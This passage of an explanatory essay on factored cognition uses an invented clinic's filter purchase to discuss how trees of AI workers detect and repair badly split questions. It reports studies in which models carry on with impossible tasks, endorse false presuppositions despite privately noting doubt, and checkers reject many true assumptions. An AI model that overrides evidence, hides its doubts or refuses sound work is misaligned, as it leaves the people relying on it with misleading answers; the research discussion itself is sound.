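A worker should be able to add a finding to any of the other replies, since she may have both a good answer and a warning. The program should also show the type of reply while the answer is still locked. Otherwise a worker who forwards #2 without reading it will also forward the warning unread.

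*Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes working software that uses a similar format. A worker can pause at any point to submit a result, ask for a revision or stop. Its message describes its progress, what is blocking it and the change requested, and includes the evidence. It can ask the planner to reword or split the task, or to provide more information, other tools or a larger budget. In one test, when the researchers removed tools from workers partway through a task, the system recovered in 92% of cases, with an average delay of 1.67 steps.

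A missing tool is easy to notice because it gets in the way. The system's instructions suggest contacting the planner about obstacles the worker can't overcome alone, but arsenic in the water doesn't stop a worker from comparing two filters. Feng and colleagues also tried having the planner check in every 5, 10 or 20 steps. Frequent checks caught more of the missing tools but cost more, and in ordinary tasks they could interrupt work that was going well. Such checks might still catch something like the arsenic report, which a worker may not think worth mentioning.

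Even an ordinary reply from a worker can change the plan if the planner reads it properly. *AOrchestra* (2026) describes a museum question in which a worker reported that the items it had received were unrelated drawings. The planner dropped its hypothesis, told the next worker to ignore those items and reached the right answer after ten attempts. In *HTN-Orchestrate* (2026), a planner can send out another worker when a report contains a gap or a disputed claim. If it runs out of time, it returns what it has found and a list of what is still missing.

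A finding that starts several levels down reaches the top only if every worker on the way up includes it in their summary. If each worker has an 80% chance of including it, it gets through three levels only 51% of the time (0.8³ = 0.512). This is a reason to pass up a pointer to the original finding, so that nobody has to decide whether to include it in a summary.

Telling the planner about a failure is not enough either. Stojanovska and colleagues looked at questions for which a website had refused access to a page. A model that did its own searching got 73% of these right, compared with 54% when it had to delegate, perhaps because the planning copy rarely learned of the refusal. They therefore told the workers to report pages they could not open, and tested this on questions about economic growth. When delegation was compulsory, the change raised GPT-5's accuracy from 35% to 44% but lowered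 the smaller gpt-oss-120b's from 73% to 64%. The test used only 30 sets of questions, so changes of this size could be largely due to chance. GPT-5 scored 89% without delegating, so most of the gap remained even with the reports.

### Whether AI workers object to a bad question

A worker who is given the chance to object may not take it. Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* with 1,036 tasks that models should have been unable to finish. They ran three strong models on solvable tasks, then removed the tools that every successful run had used. People who checked a sample agreed that over 94% of the resulting tasks were impossible. The researchers then told nine models to judge whether each task was feasible before starting, and to reply "STOP" if it wasn't. GPT-5.5 carried on with 23.5% of the impossible tasks, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B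 with 73.9%.

Cheng and colleagues report that having one model plan and another carry out the plan cut the average rate of carrying on from 54.6% to 17.5%. The single-model results for all nine models average 49.4%, so the comparison probably covers only some of them. The improvement is still large and suggests that delegation doesn't always make faults harder to see. However, a planner can spot a missing tool by reading a list before the work begins, whereas the clinic's workers had to go and find the arsenic.

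Research on questions that contain false claims is closer to the clinic's problem. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) turned about 13,000 claims into questions and requests with five strengths of presupposition, from a neutral question to a demand for an article proving the claim. Models that reason step by step before answering failed to challenge 26 to 42% of the false claims, and 37 to 70% when the request demanded an article. Reasoning improved their overall accuracy by only 2 to 11%.

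People and models often write sub-tasks as instructions, and "Explain how filter A makes this water safe" encourages agreement more than "Does filter A make this water safe?" Planners should use neutral wording by default, since it takes no extra effort.

The same study examined 240 cases in which a model had supported a false claim. In 57% of them, the model had expressed uncertainty in its reasoning but still supported the claim in its reply. A return format that asks for uncertainty separately from the answer might recover some of these doubts, although none of these studies tested that.

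Sometimes contrary evidence has even less effect. In another case from Stojanovska and colleagues, GPT-5 sent a worker to find the release year of a film called *The Calamity Club*, which is a 2026 novel. The worker came across the novel three times in its search results but then guessed 1913, and the planning copy adopted this as its final answer. Most of the models in these studies have successors, which may object more readily.

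### How far to trust a flag

Cheng and colleagues' main measure counts the impossible tasks that a model fails to stop, so a model that replied "STOP" to everything would get a perfect score and be useless. Similarly, a check for bad splits can catch most of them and still raise so many false alarms that its warnings are of little use.

Suppose 20% of splits are wrong, and a check flags 70% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones. Out of 100 splits, the check flags 14 of the 20 wrong ones and 8 of the 80 right ones. A flagged split therefore has a 14 in 22 chance of being wrong, or 64%, while an unflagged split has a 6 in 78 chance, or about 8%.

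Before any check, the odds that the split is wrong are 1 to 4. A flag is seven times as likely on a wrong split as on a right one (0.7 / 0.1), so a flag multiplies the odds by seven, to 7 to 4. A second flag from an independent check multiplies them by seven again, to 49 to 4, which is a 92% chance that the split is wrong.

Two workers shown the same workspace are not independent. They read the same notes and lack the same information, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Two copies of one AI model are likely to be even more alike. Suppose that the second worker repeats the first one's verdict half the time and otherwise judges independently. The chance of two flags is then

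- on a wrong split: 0.7 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.595
- on a right split: 0.1 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.055

Together, the two flags multiply the odds by about 10.8 instead of 49, and the chance of a fault is 73%. If the second worker always repeats the first, the chance stays at 64% however many such workers agree.

Real checks can be much worse than the one in this calculation. In *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) asked models to judge whether the assumptions behind questions were true. On a set of artificial questions, Gemini 3 Flash with web search rejected 94% of the false assumptions but also 24% of the true ones. If 20% of assumptions were false, a rejection would be right only about half the time. On questions about cancer, it rejected 96% of the false assumptions and 69% of the true ones. There, a rejection would raise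 the chance that an assumption is false from 20% to just 26%.

Wang and colleagues found that checkers tend to reject whatever they can't prove. A worker could avoid some of these rejections by reporting "cannot answer" when she has merely failed to confirm an assumption, and "false assumption" only when she has evidence against it. The arsenic report is such evidence, so it deserves more weight than a worker's feeling that the question is odd.

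They also looked at 100 real questions that people had put to chatbots and found a false assumption in about 13%. At that rate, simply answering every question scored better overall than any method they tried for catching false assumptions. That is a good argument against routinely challenging every sub-question. It applies less well to the clinic, because they scored a needless correction and a missed false assumption as equally bad. For the clinic, skipping a necessary check could leave arsenic in its drinking water, which is far worse than making a few unnecessary calls.

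Before acting on a flag, the clinic should therefore get as independent a second opinion as it can. It could give another worker the test report and the specifications of both filters, and ask which substances each filter would leave in the water. That worker should not see Q2's notes or know that anyone has raised a flag.

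## Finding the fault by asking questions about the plan

Suppose the second worker agrees that both filters would leave arsenic in the water. The clinic now knows that its plan is unsafe to follow, but not which part to change. Q1, Q2 and Q3 are all about filters, so answering them won't show where the plan went wrong. Someone has to ask a *meta-level question*, a question about the plan or the work itself.

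### Asking for other approaches

The simplest meta-level question in Ought's taxonomy appears in a workspace about how many US dimes would fill a bathtub. A worker already knows that a dime takes up 0.34 cubic centimetres. Before going further, she asks, "What are a few different ways we could approach the task #1?", where #1 points to the bathtub question. She gets back a list of five approaches and asks other workers to apply each one. If the five results differ widely, at least one approach is unsound.

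Trying five approaches takes several times as much work as trying one, but reading a list of them takes little. If the clinic's first worker had asked for such a list, it might have included "Find out what is in the water, then look for a filter that removes it." The clinic's split starts from two products instead, so seeing both would have given her a reason to ask about the water before anyone used 12 calls on costs. But the clinic's question names two filters, so all five approaches could have been ways of comparing them.

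### Reflection

A list of approaches gives alternatives to the plan but no information about the work done so far. Ought proposes a "Reflect" command for examining that work. It turns the whole tree of workspaces into data and gives the worker a pointer to it. The tree is usually too large for her to read, so she asks other workers about it. She might ask how much of the budget was spent on each kind of operation, or whether anyone searched through more than a million possibilities.

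The data can also include the workspaces above the worker's own. In one of Ought's examples, a worker asks which unit would be most useful for her answer, given where she is in the tree, and learns that it is square metres without needing to contact whoever wrote her question. This works only if the workspaces include the relevant reasons.

With a pointer #1 to the tree, the worker who found the arsenic report could ask:

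- "What decision in #1 depends on the answer to Q2?" (Whether the clinic buys filter A or B.)
- "Does any question in #1 ask what the clinic's water contains?" (No.)
- "Which questions in #1 has nobody started?" (Q3.)

The answer about the water shows which sub-question is missing. The question about the water is also easy to divide in a larger tree, because each worker can search one branch and a single "yes" settles it. "Does the plan assume that A or B will do?" is harder to divide, because no workspace states that assumption.

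### Meta-execution

Reflection examines work that workers have already done. In Christiano's *meta-execution*, a group of workers thinks about each step before anyone takes it. Normally one worker reads a workspace and decides what to do next, such as asking a sub-question or replying. In meta-execution, a second tree makes that decision:

1. The main tree reaches a point where a worker would act.
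2. The program puts the contents of her workspace behind a pointer and asks the second tree, in Ought's wording, "What action should we take in context #1?"
3. Workers in the second tree unlock parts of #1, ask one another sub-questions and return an action, such as "Ask what the clinic's water contains."
4. The program carries out that action in the main tree and repeats the process for the next step.

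If M(H) is a scheme in which human workers H choose the steps, meta-execution is M(M(H)). People still make every choice, but each choice in the main tree now comes from many small choices in a second tree.

Ought sees two benefits. A choice made without unlocking part of the context applies to every context that differs only in that part, so the program can reuse it. The second tree can also examine, piece by piece, material that would mislead a worker who read it all at once. Liam Donovan, commenting on Christiano's design, gave a similar reading as his best guess. Without the extra level, the tree would start from the specific question that needs an answer rather than from "what should the agent do next". He asked whether the extra level mainly adds security and the rest of the design mainly adds ability.

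Meta-execution is useful for changing a plan mainly because workers in the second tree reconsider the next step every time. An ordinary worker on Q2 may read the arsenic report and carry on with her comparison, but workers in the second tree could ask, "Does anything in #1 matter more than the question in #1?" and tell the main tree to reply with a warning. They still wouldn't know about Q1 and Q3 unless the context included the rest of the tree, so meta-execution works best together with reflection.

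However, it requires many calls. If choosing each step took only five calls, the clinic's 40 planned calls would become 200, and it has 60. The clinic could still use it for a few important steps, such as choosing the split.

Dividing up the decision about how to split a task may also make that decision worse. In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018), Wei Dai, a critic of parts of Christiano's approach, compares breaking down a task to translating. A good translator has knowledge she can use only when she sees a whole sentence, so workers who each see only a fragment can't use it. People may likewise rely on knowledge they can't put into words when they break down a task. Christiano accepts that his scheme would lose some abilities this way but proposes to break tasks down anyway. He hopes the system can relearn those abilities from outside sources, including human experts.

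### Searching from the top

Reflection gives workers access to the tree, but they still have to decide where to look. Once one of the signs of a bad split has raised suspicion, they can search from the top down:

1. Show a worker the main question, its sub-questions, its answer if it has one, and whatever raised the suspicion. Ask whether correct answers to these sub-questions would settle the main question.
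2. If they wouldn't, stop, because the fault is in this split or in the question above it.
3. If they would, check each sub-question in the same way, and also ask whether its answer looks doubtful.
4. Go down into the doubtful branch and repeat. If none of the sub-answers looks doubtful, the mistake probably lies in how a worker combined them.

A question at the bottom of the decomposition has no split to check, so a doubtful answer to it is an ordinary mistake and somebody should ask the question again.

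With three sub-questions per question and four levels below the top, the tree contains 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 questions. The search needs one check at the top and at most three on each level below, for a maximum of 13. In general, with *b* sub-questions per question and *d* levels below the top, it needs at most 1 + *bd* checks. With *b* = 3 and *d* = 10, that is at most 31 checks in a tree of 88,573 questions. Workers who move down a level as soon as they find a doubtful branch usually need fewer. If the fault is at the bottom of the 121-question tree and they check the branches in random order, they make nine checks on average.

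In the clinic example, the search ends at the top-level split. A worker who hasn't seen the arsenic report would probably approve it, since costs, cleaning and repairs seem to cover everything a buyer needs to know. With the report, she can see that correct answers to all three questions could still lead the clinic to buy an unsuitable filter. The workers should therefore include whatever raised the suspicion in every check.

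She can check whether the main question is also at fault by asking, "Would any set of questions about A and B tell the clinic what to buy?" The answer depends on whether a separate arsenic unit would fit, which an ordinary worker can look up.

### When the search fails

The result is guaranteed only if all 13 checks are right. If each has a 90% chance of being right and the errors are independent, all 13 are right only 25% of the time (0.9¹³). Having three workers do each check and taking the majority answer raises this to 69%, but the search then takes up to 39 calls.

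The limit of 13 also holds only if there is a single fault. If two branches look doubtful from the start, the workers have to follow both, which can take 22 checks. If the search finds a bad split near the top, it stops there, so the workers must repair that split and search again to find another one further down. Large trees will often have more than one fault. If each of the 121 questions has a 2% chance of a fault of its own, about 70% of such trees contain at least two.

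The AI research group EleutherAI saw a related problem when it tested factored cognition on nested arithmetic expressions with a model from the GPT-3 era. The model made more mistakes as the nesting got deeper, and every step had to be right for the final answer to be valid. Current models are far better at arithmetic, but each step still needs to be much more reliable in a long chain than in a short one.

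Some faults become visible only when a worker compares distant branches. Suppose the contradiction about how long cartridges for filter B will be on sale is between answers far below Q1 and Q3. If the answers that reach the top are "B is cheaper" and "A local firm can repair B", both splits look complete and neither answer looks doubtful. Comparing every pair of questions would find the conflict, but 121 questions make 7,260 pairs. It takes less work to have each worker list the assumptions behind her answer, and then compare the lists.

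One engineer recalled similar faults from past projects, where the best solution to a laser problem was sometimes a different algorithm, and a chip problem sometimes came from misunderstanding what the users needed. The engineer thought that team members need heavily overlapping knowledge to notice such faults, and that replacing ten such people with a hundred who each had a tenth of the time would wreck the project.

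### Can narrow workers debug their own tree?

The search relies on workers being able to tell a doubtful answer from a sound one. In the discussion under *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Wei Dai doubted that they could.

Wei Dai asked how a tree of workers that translates sentences would learn from a customer who sends back bad translations. A neural network learns by backpropagation, which estimates how much each part of the network contributed to an error and adjusts all the parts accordingly. He saw no comparable method for the tree.

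William Saunders, another participant, suggested running a question several times with different approaches, and keeping a store of background knowledge that workers update after feedback. Wei Dai replied that repetition doesn't help if all the workers share the same misconception, for instance because the whole field of linguistics is wrong about something. He also saw no obvious way to find which part of a large tree had caused a bad translation.

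His example was an ambiguous sentence for which the translation has to commit to one meaning. One large branch estimates how likely meaning A is, and another does the same for meaning B. The tree chooses A, and the customer says it should have been B. A programmer debugging ordinary translation software could use her own feel for the language to judge whether an intermediate result was sensible, then trace the error further down. A worker who sees only a fragment of the sentence can't do that.

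Saunders answered that the workers could start from the final answer, because it is the only one for which they know the right result. For each sub-answer, a worker asks how it would have to change to make the answer above it more correct. Other workers then do the same one level down. Each worker receives a target from above, so nobody has to judge a result in isolation.

Ought's multiplication example, which splits 351 × 5019 into 300 × 5019, 50 × 5019 and 1 × 5019, shows the appeal of this idea and its main difficulty. If the worker on 300 × 5019 drops a zero, the total comes to 406,539, and someone who knows the right total can see that it is 1,355,130 too low. But raising any of the three products by that amount would correct the total, so she has to check them to find the wrong one. If the top worker instead leaves out 1 × 5019 when splitting the problem, passing the correction down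 would mean asking a worker to change a correct answer.

Wei Dai raised both difficulties in general terms, noting that any of several changes lower in the decomposition might explain an error, and that the fault sometimes lies in the step that combines the answers. He also feared that following every possible cause would take exponential time. Saunders thought that workers could visit each question once and do a fixed amount of work on it, so that one round of correction would take about as much work as the original run. They could also record their methods, so that a correction could change those too. He admitted that several rounds might be necessary, and that trying out combinations of changes could become exponential. Both wondered whether they were on the right track.

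Christiano did not expect to use such a mechanism. If something went wrong, he would add the case to a store of experience and rely on whatever method makes decisions from that store. He wanted the system to make fewer errors in the first place. He called searching for trees that happen to perform well "scary business" because it would bring back the usual problems of machine learning.

Accumulated experience won't help a clinic that buys only one filter. The clinic can use Saunders's method without knowing the right answer, because it knows that the right answer must leave its water free of arsenic. A worker can ask which of the answers to Q1, Q2 and Q3 would have to change to guarantee that. No correct answer about costs, repairs or how A and B compare would guarantee it, so the fault is in the split or the main question. Wei Dai's objection is strongest when there is no such fact to work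 back from, but there usually is one when a surprising finding has started the search.

### Ought's own doubt about reflection

Ought points out a possible "bootstrapping issue" and offers no solution to it. Workers who can't see the whole of a large computation will probably find it hard to reason about, for the same reasons that they find other complex problems hard. If they could reason about it, they could find out why their divided work fails, but they may not be able to until the failure has been fixed.

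How much this matters depends on the question. Even someone who could never have planned the purchase can easily check whether any workspace mentions the contents of the water. It is much harder to check whether three sub-questions would settle the choice of a filter, because judging the list takes nearly the same knowledge as writing it. Someone who didn't think of arsenic while writing the split is unlikely to think of it while checking.

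The clinic can escape the circle because the test report contains information the first workers didn't have. A worker with different knowledge, such as a water engineer, could have the same effect. The clinic can also let one person read the entire plan, since it has four questions and fits on a page, though this breaks the rule that everyone sees only a small part. Nobody can read an entire tree with thousands of questions, so Ought's worry remains for plans of that size.

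### Wentworth's objection

In 2022, John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argued more broadly that people are generally bad at splitting problems that require thought, so a method that depends on splitting leaves the hard part unsolved. He called his post an uncharitable rant and said it conveyed his intuitions, not his considered view.

One of Wentworth's examples is a business owner who needs a contract but doesn't know the law. Her lawyer does, but doesn't know what she wants. Wentworth expects an owner who is also a legal expert to get a much better contract. For centuries, businesses have had strong financial reasons to close this gap, but he thinks they still have no good general method. He also cites Ought's Relay experiment. A participant told him the shared notes were mostly useless, and that eventually somebody would ignore them and solve the whole puzzle alone.

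An owner who writes a list of questions for her lawyer can't tell whether the list is complete, because that takes legal knowledge. The same problem arises when checking a plan.

Some readers replied that companies obviously accomplish things that individuals can't. Wentworth agreed that some problems split well, citing production lines as an example. But he worried that solving AI alignment this way would mean splitting a great many sub-problems, and that a single one people can't split would spoil the result.

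Wei Dai, although skeptical of HCH, thought that Wentworth relied too heavily on human organizations. Economic theory attributes many of their inefficiencies to people's differing interests, whereas the copies in HCH would all want the same thing. Wentworth answered that he had worked at startups of about 20 people who mostly shared a goal and still had plenty of trouble coordinating. Even people who agree need to find out which part of the work led to a good or bad result. He added that workers in HCH would still tend, by reflex, to blame a wrong answer on sub-questions elsewhere in the tree. If so, their accounts of what went wrong would be unreliable in the kind of search described above.

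Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, pointed out that an organization of AI copies has to develop an elaborate way of working together only once, while a human organization has to teach it to every member. Wentworth agreed, and said that if this is what makes the method work, proposals should make it more central and people should test it now. Shah also argued that trees could grow far larger than any human organization, but Wentworth was not persuaded, because bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow.

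Wentworth's examples are good evidence that dividing knowledge between people lowers the quality of the result, but weaker evidence against revising how the work is divided. The owner and the lawyer do usually end up with a contract, often after several drafts. When the lawyer asks about something missing from the first draft, the owner learns what she should have included. Similarly, when a clinic has no expert in both water and purchasing, a worker who can question the plan helps the clinic learn what the plan left out.

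### Why these questions need their own budget

One reader asked Wentworth what would happen if 90% or 99% of the work went into designing, monitoring and training the organization rather than into the question itself. Wentworth replied that HCH would have to do that work too, and that it looked about as hard as the original problem. Workers can always ask another question about the plan, and then about how they are examining the plan, so without a limit they could use up the whole budget.

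If there is a limit but no separate budget for questions about the plan, workers are likely to ask too few of them. A worker on Q2 with ten calls left would have to use some of those ten to question the plan. She will probably use them all on Q2, because that is what she was asked to answer. A branch that has overrun has no calls left for such questions, even though the overrun may be a sign of a bad split. Finding the fault benefits the whole tree, so the calls should come out of the top-level budget.

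The clinic could set aside five of its 20 unassigned calls for questions about the plan: one for an independent second opinion on the arsenic, one to query the tree through reflection, one to check the top split, and two to find out whether an arsenic unit would fit. Checking the top split is worth one call if it has more than about a 5% chance of keeping the clinic from wasting the 21 calls needed to finish the plan.

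In the tree of 121 questions, a full search takes 13 checks, about a tenth of the calls needed to give every question one call. A budget of 13 calls would be enough for one search with a single worker per check, but not for the majorities of three that make the search more reliable. In Christiano's design, a worker who runs out of budget must reply at once, but may use the reply to ask for more and explain why. The same rule would suit a search that runs out of budget halfway, since the workers could report which branches they had cleared and which one they still doubted.

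## Whether to carry on, add to the plan or split again

Once the clinic knows roughly where the fault lies, it has to decide what to do with its remaining calls. It can carry on with the old plan, *patch* the plan by adding or rewording a sub-question within the same split, *re-split* the question into a new set of sub-questions, or stop.

### Counting only future costs

For each option, the workers estimate how many more calls it needs and how likely it is to produce an answer the clinic can use. They then choose the option with the highest net value:

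net value = (chance of a useful answer × value of a useful answer) − calls still to make

The formula leaves out the 19 calls already made because they are a *sunk cost*, which no option can recover. Subtracting 19 from every option would not change their order. The results of those calls do matter if a new plan can use them, because it then needs fewer calls.

People easily confuse having done a lot of work with being nearly finished. Suppose the arsenic report had turned up with one call left in the plan. Carrying on would then take one call instead of 21, which favours it, but the 39 calls already made would not be a further reason to carry on.

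The clinic also has to measure answers and calls in the same unit. Suppose a useful answer is worth 100 calls, meaning the clinic would allow up to 100 calls if they were certain to produce one. It has allowed 60, so it presumably values the answer at more than 60 calls.

### The clinic's options

All the figures in this table are invented, like the clinic itself.

| Option | Calls still to make | Chance of a useful answer | Net value in calls |
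|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 21 | 0.1 | 10 − 21 = −11 |
| Patch with a sub-question on an arsenic unit | 27 | 0.35 | 35 − 27 = 8 |
| Re-split and reuse earlier work | 25 | 0.8 | 80 − 25 = 55 |
| Re-split and reuse nothing | 30 | 0.8 | 80 − 30 = 50 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Carrying on still has a 0.1 chance of working because the test report may be out of date or describe a different tap. The patch adds six calls to find out whether a separate arsenic unit could stand next to filter A or B. It has only a 0.35 chance of working because the clinic may not have the space or money for a second unit.

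A re-split would start from what is in the water and look for equipment that removes it, so the workers could drop most of the remaining comparison of A and B. The 19 calls already made matter to this decision only because reusing their results saves five calls.

The chances of success are guesses, but they would have to be badly wrong to change the choice. Re-splitting with reuse takes two fewer calls than patching and is more than twice as likely to succeed, so it is the better of the two whatever the answer is worth. If the answer is worth 100 calls, re-splitting would still be the best choice with a 0.34 chance of success instead of 0.8. Carrying on would be better than stopping only if a useful answer were worth more than 210 calls, and re-splitting would then net over 140 calls.

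The clinic can't try the patch first and re-split if that fails. Once it has used the five calls it set aside for questions about the plan, it will have 36 left, enough for any one option in the table. A failed patch would leave only nine, far too few for a new plan.

A value of zero for stopping is slightly too low, because the clinic could use one call to pass the arsenic report to whoever buys the filter. That warning would be useful even without a recommendation.

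### When the plan may be right after all

The table assumes that the old split is wrong. If it is right, carrying on has a 0.8 chance of a useful answer and nets 80 − 21 = 59. Let *f* be the chance that the split is at fault. On average, carrying on then nets

59 × (1 − *f*) − 11 × *f* = 59 − 70*f*

Suppose a new plan would be equally good in either case, so re-splitting with reuse always nets 55. Re-splitting is then the better choice when 59 − 70*f* is less than 55, which means *f*, the chance of a fault, must exceed 4/70 (about 6%). If re-splitting took 40 calls instead of 25, it would net 40, and *f* would have to exceed 19/70 (about 27%).

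In both cases, the workers find the break-even chance of a fault by dividing the extra calls that a re-split needs by the loss from following a bad plan, which is 100 × (0.8 − 0.1) = 70 calls. A more valuable answer lowers this threshold. If the answer were worth 200 calls, a 25-call re-split would be justified once the chance of a fault exceeded about 3%.

A threshold as low as 6% makes sense only when the workers have learned something that improves the next plan. The 0.8 chance of a useful answer after re-splitting assumes that they know about the arsenic and can split the question accordingly. Without a finding like that, the new split is as much of a guess as the old one. If 20% of splits are wrong, the chance of a useful answer is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.66 with either split, and re-splitting only adds four calls. The threshold therefore doesn't justify re-splitting when nothing has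 happened, even though a split without a flag still had an 8% chance of being wrong in the earlier example of a check for bad splits.

They may also make new mistakes. If the chance of success under the new plan is 0.7 instead of 0.8, re-splitting nets 45 and the break-even point rises from 6% to 20%. Because a slightly lower estimate moves the break-even point this much, anyone who relies on the 6% should be fairly confident about the new plan.

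### Costs missing from the calculation

The comparison leaves out delay. At 15 minutes each, the four extra calls needed to split the task again take an hour if the workers make them one after another. An hour's delay hardly matters when choosing a filter that should last five years, unless a supplier's offer expires that evening.

It also treats a wrong answer as worth nothing, although buying the wrong filter would harm the clinic. Suppose every failure produces a misleading answer that does as much harm as losing 50 calls. Carrying on would then net −56 calls and re-splitting 45, which widens the gap between them from 66 calls to 101.

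Other people may have started to rely on the old plan. The clinic's accountant may have reserved money on the basis of Q1, or a repair firm may be holding a date. The work of undoing these arrangements belongs in the comparison because it still lies ahead, even though the arrangements were made in the past. A cancellation fee belongs there too, but a deposit that the firm won't return is a sunk cost. If undoing arrangements added the equivalent of 15 calls to a re-split, the clinic's total would rise from 25 to 40, and the re-split would be worthwhile only if the chance of a fault were above 27%.

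### How long to think about the choice

Improving these estimates uses calls too. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald studied when further computation is worthwhile. *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3* (Liu, 1999), a summary of a chapter from their book *Do the Right Thing*, lists two cases in which it isn't: the time it takes outweighs the gain, or the result can't make a difference.

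The *value of a computation* is the expected value of the best choice after it, minus the value of the best choice now, minus the cost of the computation. The clinic can apply this to the two calls it set aside for finding out whether an arsenic unit would fit. Its best option at present is to re-split, which nets 55. Suppose there is one chance in three that a unit fits. If it does, the patch has a 0.95 chance of success, nets 68 and becomes the best option. If it doesn't, the patch has a 0.05 chance and the clinic re-splits as before. Averaging the two cases gives the 0.35 in the table. The value of asking is

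(1/3 × 68 + 2/3 × 55) − 55 − 2 = 2.3 calls

The question is therefore barely worth asking if it takes two calls, and would not be worth asking if it took five. If good news about the unit raised the patch's chance of success only to 0.8, the patch would net 53 and the clinic would re-split regardless of the answer, so asking would not help this decision even if it took no calls.

By the same reasoning, the clinic should use fewer than five calls to check which of its old results still hold, because reusing them saves five.

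According to Liu, the chapter assumes that the agent knows what each action will lead to and is unsure only of how much the outcome is worth. The clinic doesn't know whether a new split will lead to a useful answer. Its estimates are therefore rougher than the theory requires, and a calculated gain of 2.3 calls could easily be a loss. The 47-call gap between re-splitting and patching leaves much more room for error. Unless the arsenic unit looks promising, the workers can stop deliberating and begin the new plan.

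### Repairing an old plan or making a new one

Researchers in automated planning have long disagreed about a similar choice, whether a program should repair its plan or make a new one when the goal changes or something unexpected happens. A plan here is a sequence of actions meant to lead from a starting situation to a goal. Each action has conditions that must hold beforehand and effects that change the situation. Repair sounds easier, since most of the planning is already done.

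Nebel and Koehler (1995), in *Plan Reuse versus Plan Generation*, showed that reusing a plan gives no provable saving over planning from scratch in the worst case. For hard planning problems, this is true even if the new goal differs from the old one in a single condition, because a small change in the goal can require a completely different plan.

Repairing a plan can even be harder than making a new one. Nebel and Koehler identified a kind of problem that a program can solve quickly from scratch, but that becomes NP-complete if the program has to keep as many of the old steps as possible. It then has to find the working plan that keeps the most of the old one, rather than just any plan that works.

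They still expected reuse to save time in some situations. For example, a manufacturing planner adapts the production plan for one product to a similar product, and similar designs do lead to similar plans. But they thought keeping as much of an old plan as possible makes sense only if dropping a planned step has a cost, such as a cancellation fee in the clinic's case. Without such costs, the workers should keep whatever is obviously useful and not try hard to save the rest.

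Fox, Gerevini and colleagues (2006), in *Plan stability*, argue for repairing the old plan. They argue that stability, the similarity of the new plan to the old one, is valuable in itself. They built a repair method on LPG, an existing planning program, and compared it with planning from scratch. Repair kept more of the old plan and could also be more efficient.

*HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (2025) discusses this result for hierarchical task networks, in which a program plans by breaking large tasks into smaller ones. Of the methods in this literature, these are the most similar to a tree of questions. The paper gives military operations and warehouse automation as examples of settings where outside events or other agents can spoil a plan partway through.

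The two results are compatible because one concerns the hardest possible cases and the other a set of practical tests. Neither applies fully to the clinic, because a planning program has a model of what its actions do and can use it to verify that a repaired plan reaches the goal. The clinic's workers can't verify a patched split this way, and they estimate it has only a 35% chance of giving a useful answer. Speed is therefore a weak argument for patching a badly split question.

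Stability is a better argument for patching, because someone who has approved the old plan needs to read only the changes. If the clinic counts one call for checking each new sub-question, a re-split into four questions nets 51 calls instead of 55, and the patch nets 7 instead of 8. The difference is too small to matter for this plan, but it could matter for a plan with hundreds of questions, where a small patch spares somebody days of reading.

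### Web agents that re-plan after a failure

In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) tested AI agents that had to choose between repairing a plan and starting over. The 104 tasks took place on live websites and included finding the GameStop shop nearest a given postcode and setting it as the user's home store.

1. A language model wrote a plan made up of subgoals.
2. The model tried to achieve each subgoal by clicking, typing and searching, and a model acting as judge decided whether it had succeeded.
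3. If a subgoal failed after several attempts, the model looked at what had happened and stated whether the plan was salvageable. If so, it listed the remaining steps. If not, it wrote a new plan from scratch.

Each agent could re-plan only once. It wrote its plans either in ordinary language or in PDDL, a formal language in which every action has stated conditions and effects. The researchers derived human plans for the same tasks from experts' notes on the essential steps, and a model compared the agents' plans with these. The table shows the results for the main model, GPT-5 nano, in percent.

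| Measure | Ordinary language, before | Ordinary language, after | Formal, before | Formal, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human steps with a perfect match in the agent's plan | 60.6 | 56.1 | 67.7 | 59.0 |
| Human steps missing from the agent's plan | 4.2 | 4.0 | 2.2 | 14.5 |
| Agent's steps with no human counterpart | 29.4 | 35.0 | 15.4 | 15.4 |

After re-planning, the agent's plans resembled the human plans less, but Aghzal and colleagues report that it completed substantially more subgoals and more whole tasks. They think exploring the website first led to plans the agent could carry out. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of two other models in the study, gained very little from re-planning.

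Part of the fall in perfect matches may come from the method. An agent that called its old plan salvageable had instructions to leave out the steps it had finished, so a comparison with the full human plan could count those steps as missing. This might explain some of the rise in missing steps from 2.2% to 14.5% in the formal plans. It doesn't explain the mismatches in the ordinary-language plans, where missing steps hardly changed and the agent tended to break human steps into smaller ones and add steps of its own.

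The divergence is a reason for a person who checks revised plans not to judge them against her own. She would have given these plans lower marks as they became more useful. On a website, she could wait to see whether the agent set the right home store. The clinic's checker can't wait for the result, because a filter may seem to work well while leaving arsenic in the water. She can instead ask which finding explains each change. The test report explains adding a question about arsenic, but not dropping the one about repairs.

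The study also gives a reason not to blame the plan too quickly, since most attempts failed even when the plan was sound. With the human plans and no re-planning, GPT-5 nano completed 36.4% of the tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 29.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 17.3%. These are small, cheap models from 2025, and stronger ones may do much better. For the models tested, though, a failed subgoal was weak evidence of a bad plan, so *f* in the clinic's formula should rise only a little after a failure of that kind. It should rise much more after the arsenic report, which bears directly on whether the plan can work.

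The success rates are approximate because a model did the judging. The researchers checked 50 of its verdicts on whole tasks by hand and agreed with 43. They also checked 50 of its verdicts on subgoals and agreed with 41.

### Clinging to finished work

The sunk cost fallacy is keeping to a bad plan because of what you have already put into it. Ought's scheme may give some protection, because the worker who receives a surprising answer usually didn't do the earlier work and so takes no pride in it. But if she looks through the tree, she will see that 12 calls went into the costs of A and B, and she may be reluctant to waste them.

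The web agents persisted with actions that didn't work. In one run, an agent had to choose a theme park from a menu. When the selection failed, it reopened the menu and tried the same selection twice more, failing each time. Aghzal and colleagues attribute 10.4% of GPT-5 nano's failures and 16.7% of Claude Haiku 4.5's to repeating one action more than three times. About a third of GPT-5 nano's actions changed nothing on the page.

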